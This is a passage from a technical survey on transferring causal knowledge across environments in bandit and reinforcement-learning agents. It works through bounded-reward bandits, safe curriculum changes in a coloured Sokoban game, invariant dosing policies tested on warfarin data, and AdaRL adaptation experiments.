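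Park and Lee apply these limits within a factor, multiply the result by the factors that are known exactly, and sum the products. When several formulas are available, they keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If no source narrows the range for a reward between 0 and 1, it stays at 0 to 1. The 2026 version corrects the conditions under which data on a larger factor can bound a smaller one.

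One of their simulated problems shows how ranges can eliminate actions. The learner may set $B$ alone, or $A$ and $B$ together. The selection node points at $A$, and the source has data from experiments that set $B$.

| Action | Range from source data | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| $B=0$ | 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| $B=1$ | 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| $A=0, B=0$ | 0.17 to 1 | 1.00 |
| $A=0, B=1$ | 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.55 |
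| $A=1, B=0$ | 0.83 to 1 | 1.00 |
| $A=1, B=1$ | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.59 |

If the learner sets only $B$, then $A$ follows a mechanism that may have changed, so nothing from Houston carries over. If it also sets $A$, that mechanism no longer matters. Setting $A=1$ and $B=0$ yields at least 0.83, while two other actions can yield at most 0.80, so the learner can drop those two without trying them.

Considering actions that nobody can take gives another upper limit on a treatment's success rate. If Boston's physicians could set blood pressure directly, along with the anti-diabetic drug, they could do at least as well as with any real treatment. So if the best combination of the two succeeded in 90 percent of patients, no treatment on the list could succeed in more. Park and Lee calculate this limit for every subset of the variables that are beyond the learner's control, and use the lowest one.

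### The clipped-bound algorithm

The learner then starts to act in the new environment. A standard approach is to compute an optimistic estimate for each action, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner tries it more often, and to choose the action with the highest estimate. An action can score highly because it has done well or because the learner has rarely tried it. Park and Lee's algorithm, TRUCB, also caps each estimate at the action's upper bound $b_x$, which is either its own upper bound from the source data or the ceiling, whichever is lower. In the 2026 version, the capped estimate is

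$$\min\left\{\; \hat\mu_x + \sqrt{\frac{2 v_x \zeta}{n_x}} + \frac{2\zeta}{3 n_x}\,,\;\; b_x \right\}$$

Here $\hat\mu_x$ is the average reward of action $x$ over its $n_x$ trials so far. The number $\zeta = \log(2\kappa T^2)$ depends on the number of remaining actions $\kappa$ and the number of rounds $T$. The lower bound $\ell_x$ enters through $v_x$, the largest value of $\mu(1-\mu)$ for any $\mu$ between $\ell_x$ and $b_x$. A reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ can't have a variance above $\mu(1-\mu)$, so an action whose range lies close to 0 or 1 has little noise and needs only a small margin. (The 2025 version used the lower bound differently, raising any estimate that fell below it.)

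For bandits, regret usually means the total expected reward lost over all rounds. Write $g_x$ for the amount by which action $x$ falls short of the best action, and $\mu_{\text{best}}$ for the best action's expected reward. If the transferred bounds are valid and the learner has time to try each remaining action once, its expected regret is at most

$$\sum_x g_x \;+\; \zeta \sum_{x:\; g_x > 0,\; b_x \ge \mu_{\text{best}}} \left( \frac{32\, v_x}{g_x} + \frac{8}{3} \right) + 1$$

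Both sums run over the actions that remain after elimination. The first is the loss from trying each of them once. The second includes only the inferior actions whose upper bounds do not rule out their being best. It grows with the logarithm of $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An inferior action with an upper bound below $\mu_{\text{best}}$ gets at most two trials in expectation, however long the learner runs.

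### What the simulations measured

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* tests the algorithm on three small simulated systems, for 10,000 rounds each and with 1,000 repetitions. The figures are average total regret:

| Learner | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, standard margin | 247.1 | 67.1 | 248.6 |
| Possibly optimal actions, standard margin | 94.8 | 67.1 | 132.7 |
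| Possibly optimal actions, new margin | 38.1 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| TRUCB with transferred bounds | 13.0 | 55.4 | 32.2 |

The last two rows use the same type of margin, so the difference between them shows the value of the source data. In system 1, the diagram reduces nine actions to six and the source data remove two more, which cuts regret from 38.1 to 13.0. In system 3, the diagram reduces 27 actions to seven and the source data reduce them to four. Much of the improvement over the standard learner would occur without any source data, because it comes from the diagram and the new margin.

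System 2 has three actions, and the data rule out none of them. Valid bounds can increase regret in this system. When Park and Lee used the source bounds without the ceiling, regret rose to 123.9, about twice that of the learner with no transferred bounds. The worse of the two interventions had the looser upper bound (0.145, compared with 0.100 for the better one), so capping the estimates initially favoured it. The ceiling lowers both caps to 0.096, which removes that advantage. Even with the ceiling, results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 60.7 compared with 5.9 for the standard learner.

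These results replace the ones from 2025, in which TRUCB had 37 to 55 percent as much regret as a learner restricted to possibly optimal actions. Park and Lee now write that their original test on system 2 did not show that the ceiling caused the improvement.

The simulations favour the method in two ways. The learner receives the exact source probabilities, whereas Houston's hospitals would have to estimate them from a finite number of patients. The simulated source and target also have identical numerical settings, even though the selection nodes allow the environments to differ. The tests therefore show how much correct bounds can help, but not how well the method works with a wrong diagram or noisy source data.

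### Learning whose environment is similar

Park and Lee's learner knows from the start where the selection nodes are, but the agents in *Exploiting Causal Structure for Transportability in Online, Multi-Agent Environments* (Browne and Forney, 2022) have to find out. In the paper's motivating example, several agents choose advertisements for different websites, and each can watch what the others show and who clicks. The choice of advertisement, $X$, affects a viewer's fear of missing out, $W$, which affects clicking, $Y$. The viewer's age, $Z$, affects both the choice and the click.

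Every agent knows this diagram but not which mechanisms it shares with the others. It begins by assuming that they all differ, with a selection node on every variable for every other agent. As data accumulate, it compares its own estimate of how each variable depends on its direct causes with the same estimate from another agent's data. If the two are close enough, it removes the node. The agent can then pool data separately for each factor of

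$$P(Y=1 \mid do(x), z) = \sum_w P(Y=1 \mid z, w)\; P(w \mid x)$$

Suppose another website's viewers develop a fear of missing out in the same way but click for different reasons. Data from that website can improve the estimate of $P(w \mid x)$ but would bias the estimate of $P(Y=1 \mid z, w)$.

Browne and Forney compared four ways of using other agents' data. They ran groups of four agents for 3,000 rounds in 1,600 randomly generated sets of environments. The probability that two environments differed in a given mechanism varied widely. The table shows regret averaged over four standard rules for when to explore:

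| Use of other agents' data | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Use everything | 97.8 |
| Use nothing | 23.9 |
| Use an agent's data only if no remaining difference affects the reward | 21.3 |
| Use each factor that appears to match | 7.4 |

Pooling everything was about four times as bad as learning alone. Accepting or rejecting each agent's data as a whole barely helped, because few environments matched closely enough. Nearly all the benefit came from pooling by factor. Among the groups that pooled by factor, the one whose agents all explored at random at first did best, with a regret of 5.2. Early exploration produces the data that agents need to discover what they share.

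The earlier example of language skill showed that data alone can't reveal where selection nodes belong. Browne and Forney's agents manage it because their environments have no unobserved confounders and every agent records all the direct causes. Under those conditions, a mechanism can be estimated directly from data, and two estimates can be compared. The result also depends on how close counts as close enough. A strict threshold delays sharing until it is of little use, and a loose one mixes data from environments that differ. Browne and Forney chose a threshold that worked well in their simulations. (Bandits in which part of the context is hidden come up again with offline data.)

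### Why bandits suit the theory

A bandit's policy is a choice from a short list of actions, and each action's value is the kind of effect that transportability theory was designed to compute. Once the learner knows those values, or good enough bounds on them, it can find the best policy by comparing them. Experts can also draw and check a diagram of five or six variables. Size affects the computation too, because if an action's reward has $d$ factors and each has $z$ candidate formulas, there can be $z^d$ combinations to evaluate.

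The learner also continues to see rewards after deployment, so Houston's data don't have to identify the best treatment. If the data leave a range of 0 to 1 for every treatment, the learner will need some extra trials in Boston, but it will still come to favour the best one.

This protection covers only actions still on the list. Suppose the engineers forget both selection nodes in the drug example and treat Houston's success rates as exact for Boston. Giving everyone both drugs then appears to have a success rate of 0.68, higher than any alternative, so the algorithm removes the other five actions. The real rate in Boston is 0.44. Even after poor results, the learner has no other action to try, so it loses 0.32 per patient for as long as it runs. With the selection nodes in place, it would have kept all six actions and learned to give everyone the anti-diabetic drug alone, as would a learner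 without Houston's data.

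## Coloured Sokoban: which changes leave the best decision rule intact

The learner in Boston could find the best treatment by comparing six expected rewards. An agent that plays a long game has too many possible policies for that, so engineers often train it first on a series of easier versions of the game, called a curriculum. The agent will earn different rewards in the full game, but the engineers hope the decision rules it learned will still be the best ones. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) works out when this hope is justified.

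Unlike the researchers in the earlier cases, curriculum designers know exactly where the selection nodes belong, because they create each training environment by changing the full game. They need background knowledge only for the rest of the diagram.

### A yellow box that isn't worth pushing

In the video game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto marked squares. Li and colleagues' version has one box, one goal and a hidden variable $U_t$, which at every step is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. When $U_t = 0$, the box looks yellow and pushing it into the goal gives a reward of 10. When $U_t = 1$, the box looks blue and the same push gives a reward of −10. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1. The agent sees its own location $L_t$, the box's location $B_t$ and the box's colour $C_t$.

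```
Hidden cause:   U_t → C_t        U_t → R_t
Reward:         B_t → R_t ← A_t
Policy:         L_t → A_t        B_t → A_t        C_t → A_t
Next step:      (L_t, B_t, A_t) → L_t+1        (L_t, B_t, A_t) → B_t+1
```

The best policy is to bring the box next to the goal, wait until it turns yellow, and push. The wait lasts three steps on average, so the expected total reward from that position is $10 - 3(0.1) = 9.7$.

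Suppose a designer tries to simplify the game by making the box yellow at every step. The hidden variable still varies and still determines the reward, so a push into the goal is now worth

$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} - 10 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} = -5$$

Waiting no longer helps, because the box looks the same whether a push will earn 10 or lose 10, so the agent learns never to push. If a push ends the game, this is the better choice as long as fewer than 50 steps remain, since each step of waiting reduces the reward by only 0.1. In the full game, an agent with this rule ignores yellow boxes that are worth 10. Making every box blue causes the same problem.

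The designer's change puts a selection node on the colour, which creates the path $S \to C_t \leftarrow U_t \to R_t$. Colour is a collider on this path, like language skill in the two-city example, so an agent that uses colour to choose its action opens the path by conditioning on it. In the full game, a yellow box always means a gain, but in the simplified game it means a three-in-four chance of a loss.

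A colour-blind agent would not make this mistake, because a push would be worth $-5$ to it in both games and its best rule would be the same. Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on what the agent can see as well as what the designer changed.

### The criterion for a safe change

To test a change, draw the full game's diagram with the policy's arrows into each action, and add a selection node $S$ for every variable whose mechanism the designer has altered. Write $O_i$ for everything the agent uses as input at step $i$. The change is safe for the action $A_i$ if

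$$S \;\perp\!\!\!\perp\; \{R_i, R_{i+1}, \dots\} \;\mid\; A_i,\, O_i$$

The action and its inputs must d-separate the selection nodes from all the rewards the action can still influence. Li and colleagues call the altered variables "editable" when this condition holds.

Moving the agent and the box to different starting squares passes the test for every action. The starting squares can affect later rewards only through the current locations, which the agent sees.

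To see why the test works, start with the last action of the game, at step $H$. For an input $o$, the best choice is

$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R_H \mid o, a]$$

If $S$ is d-separated from $R_H$, this expected reward is the same in both games for every action, so the same action, or set of tied actions, is best in both. Once the last rule is settled, the same argument applies to the action before it, and so on back to the first. This requires the change to be safe for all the later actions too. Li and colleagues prove that the change is safe for them, provided the agent's inputs summarize everything in the past that matters for its future rewards.

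We compare actions separately for each input, so the best rule doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. As with the delivery robot that sees the wet floor, engineers may know that the agent's rule is the best one without being able to calculate its expected reward. The transport formula can condition on anything the engineers have measured, but a decision rule can use only what the agent sees, which is why the robot that couldn't see the floor needed a new rule.

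Li and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote. They write that transportability is about estimating unknown effects across domains, while they study whether an optimal policy generalizes. Bareinboim (2020) also lists curriculum design and transportability as separate tasks in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

A change that fails the test may still be harmless. Suppose the designer makes yellow boxes more common by changing the distribution of $U_t$. Because $U_t$ is an input to both the colour and the reward, both need selection nodes, and the node on the reward is enough to make the change fail the test. But a yellow box still guarantees a reward of 10, so pushing it remains the best choice.

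Many changes that matter at deployment rightly fail the criterion. On a smoother warehouse floor, the robot has to brake earlier, even if it can see everything relevant to its reward. The selection node points to the next state, which affects the next reward, and the robot can't observe that state before it acts. Li and colleagues remark in an appendix that designers may change any state variable if the agent observes all the direct causes of the reward. Their own criterion contradicts this, because for $A_t$ the path $S \to Z_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$ stays open even in an ordinary Markov decision process. A changed transition is therefore safe only for actions that come after it.

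### Agreement only where both optimal policies go

Let $\pi$ be an optimal policy in the training game and $\pi^*$ an optimal policy in the full game. Write $\mathcal{O}_i(\pi)$ for the inputs that have positive probability at step $i$ when an agent follows $\pi$ in the training game, and $\mathcal{O}^*_i(\pi^*)$ for those that have positive probability under $\pi^*$ in the full game. Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that, if a change is safe for $A_i$, then

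$$\pi_i(a \mid o) = \pi_i^*(a \mid o) \quad \text{for every } o \in \mathcal{O}_i(\pi) \cap \mathcal{O}^*_i(\pi^*)$$

The intersection at the end can exclude most of the game. Suppose every training game starts with the box next to the goal and the agent behind it, so the agent learns to wait for yellow and push. In the full game, the box starts on the far side of the room. The theorem covers only the end of the route, because a policy that would walk in circles on the far side is still optimal in the training game, where the agent never gets there and so loses no reward.

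In that case the agent may never reach the part of the game that the theorem covers. A wrong first move in the full game may lead to a state that neither optimal policy would visit, and the theorem doesn't cover the next move either. An agent could therefore know exactly what to do with a yellow box beside the goal and still earn no reward from that knowledge.

This limit resembles the coverage requirement of the transport formula, but here it depends on policies as well as environments. A state that the agent visited early in training doesn't count if the optimal training policy avoids it. A state that comes up once in a million games has positive probability and so belongs to the set, but a neural network will have learned little about it. If the two sets have no input in common, as in the CoinRun case below, the theorem still holds but doesn't constrain what the agent does.

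A curriculum can fill the gaps by using several training games with different starting positions. Li and colleagues prove that the final policy is optimal in the full game if the curriculum meets the conditions on order described below and every input that occurs under the full game's best policy also occurs in at least one suitable training game. They acknowledge that nobody has an exact way to check this, and that an agent may not fully learn each training game before moving on. The second condition also refers to the best policy in the full game, which the engineers are trying to find.

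### Finding the largest safe set of changes

A designer usually wants as much freedom as possible to simplify the game. Li and colleagues' algorithm, FindMaxEdit, takes the diagram and a list of actions whose rules should carry over. It starts with an empty set and adds the variables other than actions and rewards one at a time, each with a selection node attached. After each addition, it runs the d-separation test for every action on the list and removes the variable if any test fails.

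The order of the variables doesn't matter, and there is only one largest safe set. Each selection node has a single arrow, which points away from it, so no path from one selection node to a reward can pass through another. A set of variables is therefore safe exactly when each variable in it is safe alone, and every subset of a safe set is also safe.

Applied to a three-step version of coloured Sokoban, the procedure gives these results:

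| Rules that should carry over | Variables the designer may change |
|---|---|
| Action 3 only | All locations, and the colour at steps 1 and 2 |
| Actions 2 and 3 | Locations at steps 1 and 2, and the colour at step 1 |
| All three actions | Locations at step 1 |

If the designer cares only about the last decision, they can change everything before it except the colour at the last step. These changes leave the last rule intact because the agent will see where it has ended up. To preserve all three rules, the designer may change only the starting positions.

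### Two training tasks that undo each other's work

An agent that trains in several safe environments may still end up with a bad policy. Li and colleagues show this with an abstract task that has two decisions, and in which every variable is 0 or 1 apart from the rewards. The agent sees $O_1$ before its first action and only $O_2$ before its second. In the full task, $O_1$ equals 1 with probability 1/10, and $N$ is a fair coin:

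$$
\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= 0.5 \times (O_1 \text{ XOR } A_1) \\
O_2 &= (\text{NOT } A_1) \text{ XOR } N \\
R_2 &= ((\text{NOT } O_1) \text{ XOR } A_2) \text{ AND } O_2
\end{aligned}
$$

(XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The printed formula for $R_2$ lacks brackets, and the brackets added here reproduce the printed results.) The agent earns 0.5 if its first action differs from $O_1$. It earns another 1 if its second action equals $O_1$ and $O_2$ is 1. By then it no longer sees $O_1$, so it should guess 0, which is right nine times out of ten.

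In the first training task, $O_1$ equals 1 with probability 9/10. The agent learns the correct first rule, but it also learns to guess 1 at the second step. The second task restores the original distribution of $O_1$ and removes the coin, so $O_2$ is always the opposite of $A_1$. The agent can then guarantee $O_2 = 1$ by choosing $A_1 = 0$, which is worth more than the 0.5 it usually gives up by doing so. The agent therefore overwrites the first rule while correcting the second.

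| Policy | First action | Second action | Reward in the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Opposite of $O_1$ | 0 | 0.95 |
| After the first training task | Opposite of $O_1$ | 1 | 0.55 |
| After the second training task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Returning to the first task restores one rule but ruins the other, so the agent's reward keeps alternating between 0.55 and 0.50 however often it repeats the two tasks.

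The example has a flaw, because the second change fails the test for the second action. $O_2$ is another collider, so seeing it opens the path $S \to O_2 \leftarrow A_1 \leftarrow O_1 \to R_2$. The second rule is correct only because of the particular numbers used. We can repair the example by letting the agent see $O_1$ at both steps. The first change is then safe for both actions and the second change is safe for the second action. Overwriting still occurs, with a reward in the full task of 1.00 after the first training task and 0.55 after the second.

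In the repaired example, reversing the order solves the problem. The agent first learns the second rule and reaches 0.55, then learns both rules together and reaches 1.00. Li and colleagues prove that this works in general if each training task is safe for at least the actions the previous task was safe for. (The agent's inputs must again summarize the relevant past, as the locations and colour do in Sokoban.) The original pair can't meet this condition in either order, because its first task is safe only for the first action.

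The resulting algorithm, described in a technical report by Li and colleagues, works backwards through the game. It finds the largest safe set of changes for the last action and creates a training task from it, then does the same for the last two actions, and so on until it reaches the first action. In Sokoban, the box and the agent start close to the goal in the first task and further away in each later one. Since every longer route ends near the goal, the agent keeps practising what it learned first.

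### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the curriculum generators ALP-GMM, PLR, Goal-GAN and Currot. These four programs automatically choose an agent's next training task. In coloured Sokoban, they could change where the agent and the box start, and could fix the box's colour. For the "causal" version of each generator, Li and colleagues removed only the colour changes. The agents learned from 84-by-84-pixel images of the game, and each experiment used five random seeds.

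Agents trained with the original generators did not learn to push the yellow box to the goal, and did worse than an agent trained only in the full game. Agents trained with the causal versions learned to do this and outperformed the full-game agent. In videos accompanying Li and colleagues' 2024 slides, an agent trained with the original Currot avoids pushing the box, while one trained with the causal version pushes it into the goal when it is yellow.

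The second game, Button Maze, produced the same pattern. The agent has to press a button, which turns a goal square green, and then step onto that square, which gives a reward. Before the button is pressed, the square blinks red and green at random, and stepping onto it earns a reward only 20 percent of the time. A generator that changes the square's colour removes the sign that it is safe to step there. Agents with the original generators failed to learn the game, but those with the causal versions reached the best policy. The result also held in a continuous version of the maze, where the agents received a list of numbers instead of images.

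Li and colleagues also counted how many of the tasks from the original generators were misaligned, meaning that they contained an unsafe change:

| Game | ALP-GMM | PLR | Goal-GAN | Currot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Sokoban | 68% | 69% | 66% | 68% |
| Button Maze | 88% | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Continuous Button Maze | 86% | 84% | 81% | 48% |

The 48 percent figure is very uncertain (±32 points). The generators evaluate tasks by measures such as the agent's current performance or how close a task is to the full game, neither of which shows that a colour has lost its meaning.

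These experiments are good evidence that one unsafe change can spoil a curriculum and that removing the change is enough to fix it. The evidence that the method would help elsewhere is weaker, because Li and colleagues designed the games around a misleading colour and gave the algorithm a correct diagram. They acknowledge that the method may be hard to apply when the diagram is inaccurate or the necessary knowledge is hard to get.

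In *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) make the same objection and try to do without the diagram. They train several copies of a set of small neural networks on the agent's experience. In each set, some networks predict the next state and the reward, and others reconstruct the current state and action. If the copies disagree about a new task, the task probably works differently from earlier ones. The curriculum then favours tasks that are unfamiliar in this sense and on which the agent's reward is improving. In a test where the agent steers a point through a narrow gate, this method achieved an average return of 6.17, compared with 5.6 for Currot.

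Disagreement between the copies indicates that a task is unfamiliar, but not whether its best rule is also best in the full game. Cho and colleagues also assume an environment with no hidden random inputs, which rules out a variable like $U_t$. For coloured Sokoban, somebody still has to know that the colour is a sign of the reward and not its cause. The designer can at least check this by making the box yellow at every step and pushing it into the goal many times. Three out of four pushes will lose 10, whereas every push would earn 10 if colour caused the reward.

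## Invariant policies: choosing inputs that stay reliable in new environments

The designers of a Sokoban curriculum know both the training games and the full game, but a hospital group that trains a dosing program on its own records may not know where the program will be used next. The group then has no frequencies from the new site to put into a transport formula, though it can still choose which inputs the program may use. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, propose keeping only inputs whose relation to the reward is the same in every training environment. They study bandits in which the agent sees some features of a case before it acts. Unlike Pearl and Bareinboim, they don't assume that anyone knows the diagram or where the selection nodes belong.

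### A marker that works in two hospitals

In Saengkyongam and colleagues' first example, one input has opposite meanings in different environments. In a version with round numbers, a program chooses between a low and a high dose. It receives the patient's age group $W$ (+1 for older, −1 for younger) and a blood marker $M$ (+1 or −1). An unrecorded gene $U$ is +1 in half the patients in each age group and −1 in the other half. The low dose earns a reward of $0.5W + U$, and the high dose earns the negative of that.

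The gene matters twice as much as age. The marker matches the gene in all patients at hospital A and in 90 percent at hospital B. A program trained on both hospitals' records learns to give the low dose whenever the marker is +1. The alternative is to ignore the marker and give the low dose to older patients.

| Rule | Hospital A (marker right in 100%) | Hospital B (90%) | New hospital (50%) | New hospital (0%) |
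|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Follow age | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the marker is right in a share $q$ of patients, following it gives an average reward of $2q - 1$ per patient. Dropping it therefore lowers the average reward by 0.5 in hospital A and 0.3 in hospital B, but the reward then doesn't depend on $q$.

### Which inputs are invariant

Let $K$ be a set of inputs, and draw the diagram so that only the inputs in $K$ point to the action. The selection node $S$ has one value for each environment, including those nobody has seen. The set is invariant if

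$$S \;\perp\!\!\!\perp\; R \;\mid\; K$$

This condition is close to S-admissibility, except that the policy may read only the variables in the set. In the dosing example, the relevant paths are

```
S → W → R        S → M ← U → R        A → R
```

Conditioning on age blocks the first path. The marker $M$ is a collider on the second path, like the colour of the Sokoban box, so that path is blocked as long as $M$ is not in $K$. Age alone is therefore invariant, but no set that contains the marker is.

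An input may depend on the hidden gene and still be safe. If a second marker responds to the gene in the same way in every hospital, it has no selection node, and the program can keep it as an input. An input is unsafe if it shares a hidden cause with the reward and also has a selection node, or if it is affected by such an input.

Invariance matters only when a relevant variable is unrecorded. If the hospitals recorded the gene, the program could use every input, because all the inputs together would separate $S$ from the reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best policy learned from pooled records would then be best in every environment.

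### When an invariant policy is the best choice

With the deployment environment unknown, Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment $e$ of a given set:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_e \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi, e}[R]$$

Their Theorem 1 has two parts, both about the policy that earns the most in the training environments among all policies that use an invariant set of inputs. The first part states that this policy does at least as well in every environment as always choosing the same action, provided that at least one invariant set exists, the reward mechanism never changes, and every value of the inputs can occur in every environment.

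The stronger claim, that no policy of any kind has a higher worst-case reward, needs two further assumptions. First, every hidden variable must directly affect the reward. Second, for every environment, the set must include one with the same distribution of inputs in which the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables. For Hospital A, this is a hospital with the same mix of ages and marker values, but where the marker is right only half the time.

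The proof compares each environment with its twin, where the unstable inputs are useless. No policy can therefore get more reward in the twin than the best policy based on stable inputs. That policy gets the same reward in both environments because the distribution of its inputs and their relation to the reward don't change. Another policy may do better in hospital A, but it can't do better in the twin, so its worst-case reward across environments can't be higher.

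The claim can fail without the twins. If the marker were right for at least 80 percent of patients in every hospital, following it would earn at least 0.6 in each, and the age rule would always be the worse choice.

The assumptions also exclude a common kind of change. If the gene is more frequent in the new hospital, no recorded input can block the path $S \to U \to R$, so no set of inputs is invariant. The hidden trait that is more common in Boston than in Houston causes the same problem.

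### Testing for invariance with old records

The hospitals' records reflect their own doctors' decisions, which can make a reliable input look unreliable. Suppose the doctors follow the marker nine times out of ten. Older patients then have an average reward of 0.80 in hospital A and 0.64 in hospital B, so age seems unreliable as an input. The averages differ because the doctors use the marker to choose doses, which opens the path $S \to M \to A \to R$.

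Saengkyongam and colleagues remove this path by resampling. To test a set $K$, they choose a policy $\pi_K$ that reads only $K$ and draw records with weights

$$\frac{\pi_K(a \mid k)}{\pi_0(a \mid o)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the doctors' policy, $o$ contains all the inputs and $k$ only those in $K$. The new sample looks as if $\pi_K$ had chosen the doses. If $\pi_K$ doses by age, older patients now average 0.5 in both hospitals. The program then predicts the reward from $K$ in the combined sample and tests whether its errors have the same average in each environment.

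Testing one policy per set is enough, because invariance under one policy that uses only $K$ implies invariance under every such policy. The algorithm repeats the test for every subset of the inputs, learns a policy for each subset that passes, and returns the policy with the highest estimated reward. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, so when there are more inputs, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest discarding irrelevant ones first or searching step by step.

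### The simulations and the warfarin study

The simulations used a model like the dosing example, with one stable input, one unstable input and three actions. In the first simulation, Saengkyongam and colleagues specified which input was stable. They trained an invariant policy on that input alone and another policy on both inputs, using 10,000 observations from two or six environments, and then measured regret in many unseen environments. Only the invariant policy's regret stayed below a limit however far the new environment was from the training ones.

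In the second simulation, the program had to find the invariant set itself. Over 500 repetitions, the test usually accepted the stable input at every sample size from 1,000 to 81,000. It accepted the three wrong sets less often as the sample grew. Spreading the same number of observations over more environments made the test better at rejecting the wrong sets.

The test on real patient data used records of about 5,700 people who took the blood thinner warfarin, collected by 21 research groups on four continents. The groups were sorted into four clusters by the racial makeup of their patients, as a stand-in for continents. The program used ten features to choose a low, medium or high dose, and its reward was higher the closer the dose came to the patient's known best dose. (The printed reward formula lacks a minus sign and would favour the worst dose.) Each cluster served in turn as the new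 environment, and the program trained on the other three.

On the original data, the invariant method did about as well as two methods that ignored the clusters. This is weak evidence for the method, since it shows only that requiring invariance did little harm when there was nothing to protect against. To give the method something to protect against, Saengkyongam and colleagues then removed the two genetic features and added an artificial predictor, calculated from them with a different coefficient in each cluster. The invariant method beat both alternatives in most clusters and nearly matched a version set up in advance to avoid the artificial predictor. With cluster 3 as the new environment, however, it failed to exclude that predictor.

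### Whether invariance extends to the next environment

The failure in cluster 3 illustrates the main objection to the method. The program can only test whether an input is stable across the training environments, but the input must be stable in the next one. If the marker were right in 90 percent of patients in both hospital A and hospital B, it would pass the test, but a program that followed it would still earn −1.0 in a hospital where the marker is reversed. Small differences are also hard to detect. If the marker were right in 92 percent of patients in one hospital and 90 percent in the other, a test would need several thousand patients from each to have a good chance of finding the difference.

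Saengkyongam and colleagues explicitly assume that any invariance that holds across the training environments holds in all environments. They suspect that the three training clusters were too similar for the test to detect the problem in cluster 3. Engineers can also partly check the assumption by holding out one environment at a time, as the warfarin study did. A rejection deserves more trust than an acceptance, because a rejected input has varied at least once, if the test is right, while an accepted input may have stayed stable only because the training environments were too similar. Adding training hospitals helps if they differ from each other in the same ways that the next hospital will differ from them.

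The same assumption supports methods for more complex agents. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe neural networks that learn their own features and are penalized if those features predict rewards or next states differently across environments. Such a network might keep an object's position and discard its texture and lighting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists related work on agents that face many kinds of observations and agents that learn by imitation.

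Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, keep the uncertain inputs and specify how much their mechanisms may vary. They fit a model to each subset of the data, such as each city, and use the smallest and largest coefficients as limits. They then search for the policy with the highest worst-case reward within those limits. In the dosing example, if the marker's accuracy is assumed to be between 80 and 100 percent, the chosen policy would follow the marker, and its guaranteed reward would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. In their experiments, this approach evaluated policies more accurately than standard methods, which allow any distribution within some distance of the training data, including impossible ones such as those with negative ages. However, it requires knowing the direct causes of each uncertain variable, and limits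 taken from past data can be too narrow for the next hospital.

### Keeping every input and re-estimating what changed

When Huang and colleagues introduced AdaRL in 2021, they had another reason for not discarding inputs. The more environments there are, the less they may all have in common, and the parts that differ can be useful. Their agent therefore keeps those parts and measures them again in each new environment.

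To keep the number of measurements small, AdaRL works backwards from the reward. It keeps a component of the state if the component directly affects the reward or another component that it keeps. It keeps a change factor if the factor directly affects the reward or one of those components. Huang and colleagues prove that the kept components and factors form the smallest set sufficient for learning the best policy in every environment, if the independences in the data match the graph. A factor that alters only the camera image is never in the set. The agent may need that factor to work out the state from the image, but it doesn't need the factor to choose an action once it knows the state.

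In the Cartpole test, AdaRL had to move a cart to keep a pole upright. It trained under several strengths of gravity or several cart masses, then used 50 samples from a new environment to estimate the change factor. The table shows average scores over 30 trials in which the agent observed the state directly. CAVIA and PEARL are earlier methods that also adapt to a new task from a few samples.

| What changed | One fixed policy from pooled data | Better of CAVIA and PEARL | AdaRL | Trained fully in the new environment |
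|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, within the training range | 1,099 | 1,647 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity, outside it | 205 | 435 | 508 | 694 |
| Cart mass, within the training range | 749 | 2,140 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Cart mass, outside it | 371 | 973 | 1,002 | 1,406 |

AdaRL reached 84 to 89 percent of the fully trained agent's score within the training range and 71 to 73 percent outside it. Scores varied a lot between trials, and AdaRL's lead over the better of the two rival methods was small when the cart's mass changed. Huang and colleagues' proof that the graph can be learned from data applies only to agents that observe the state directly, although AdaRL also did well when given images.

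A follow-up, *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022), lets the change factors vary over time. The data determine the whole graph if the agent observes the factors. Otherwise, the data determine most of the graph, but not how the factors influence one another.

In the dosing example, re-estimation can earn more than invariance. A program that gives random doses to the first 50 patients in a new hospital can estimate $2q - 1$ with a standard error of at most 0.16. These patients earn 0 on average, so the program loses 25 compared with the age rule. If the marker is always right, the program then gains 0.5 per patient over the age rule and recovers the loss after 50 more patients, and it gains just as much if the marker is always wrong, by doing the opposite of what the marker indicates. The age rule remains the safer choice where experimenting on patients is not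 allowed, or where the marker's accuracy changes again before the program recovers its loss.

### Matching mechanisms between different positions

AdaRL assumes that each mechanism keeps its place in the graph. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, study predictions in which a mechanism reappears somewhere else. In their first example, $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and $Y$ are digits, and $Y$ is a difference with occasional random errors:

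$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{source: } \; Y &= X_1 - X_2 + \text{noise} \pmod{10} \\
\text{target: } \; Y &= X_3 - X_2 + \text{noise} \pmod{10}
\end{aligned}
$$

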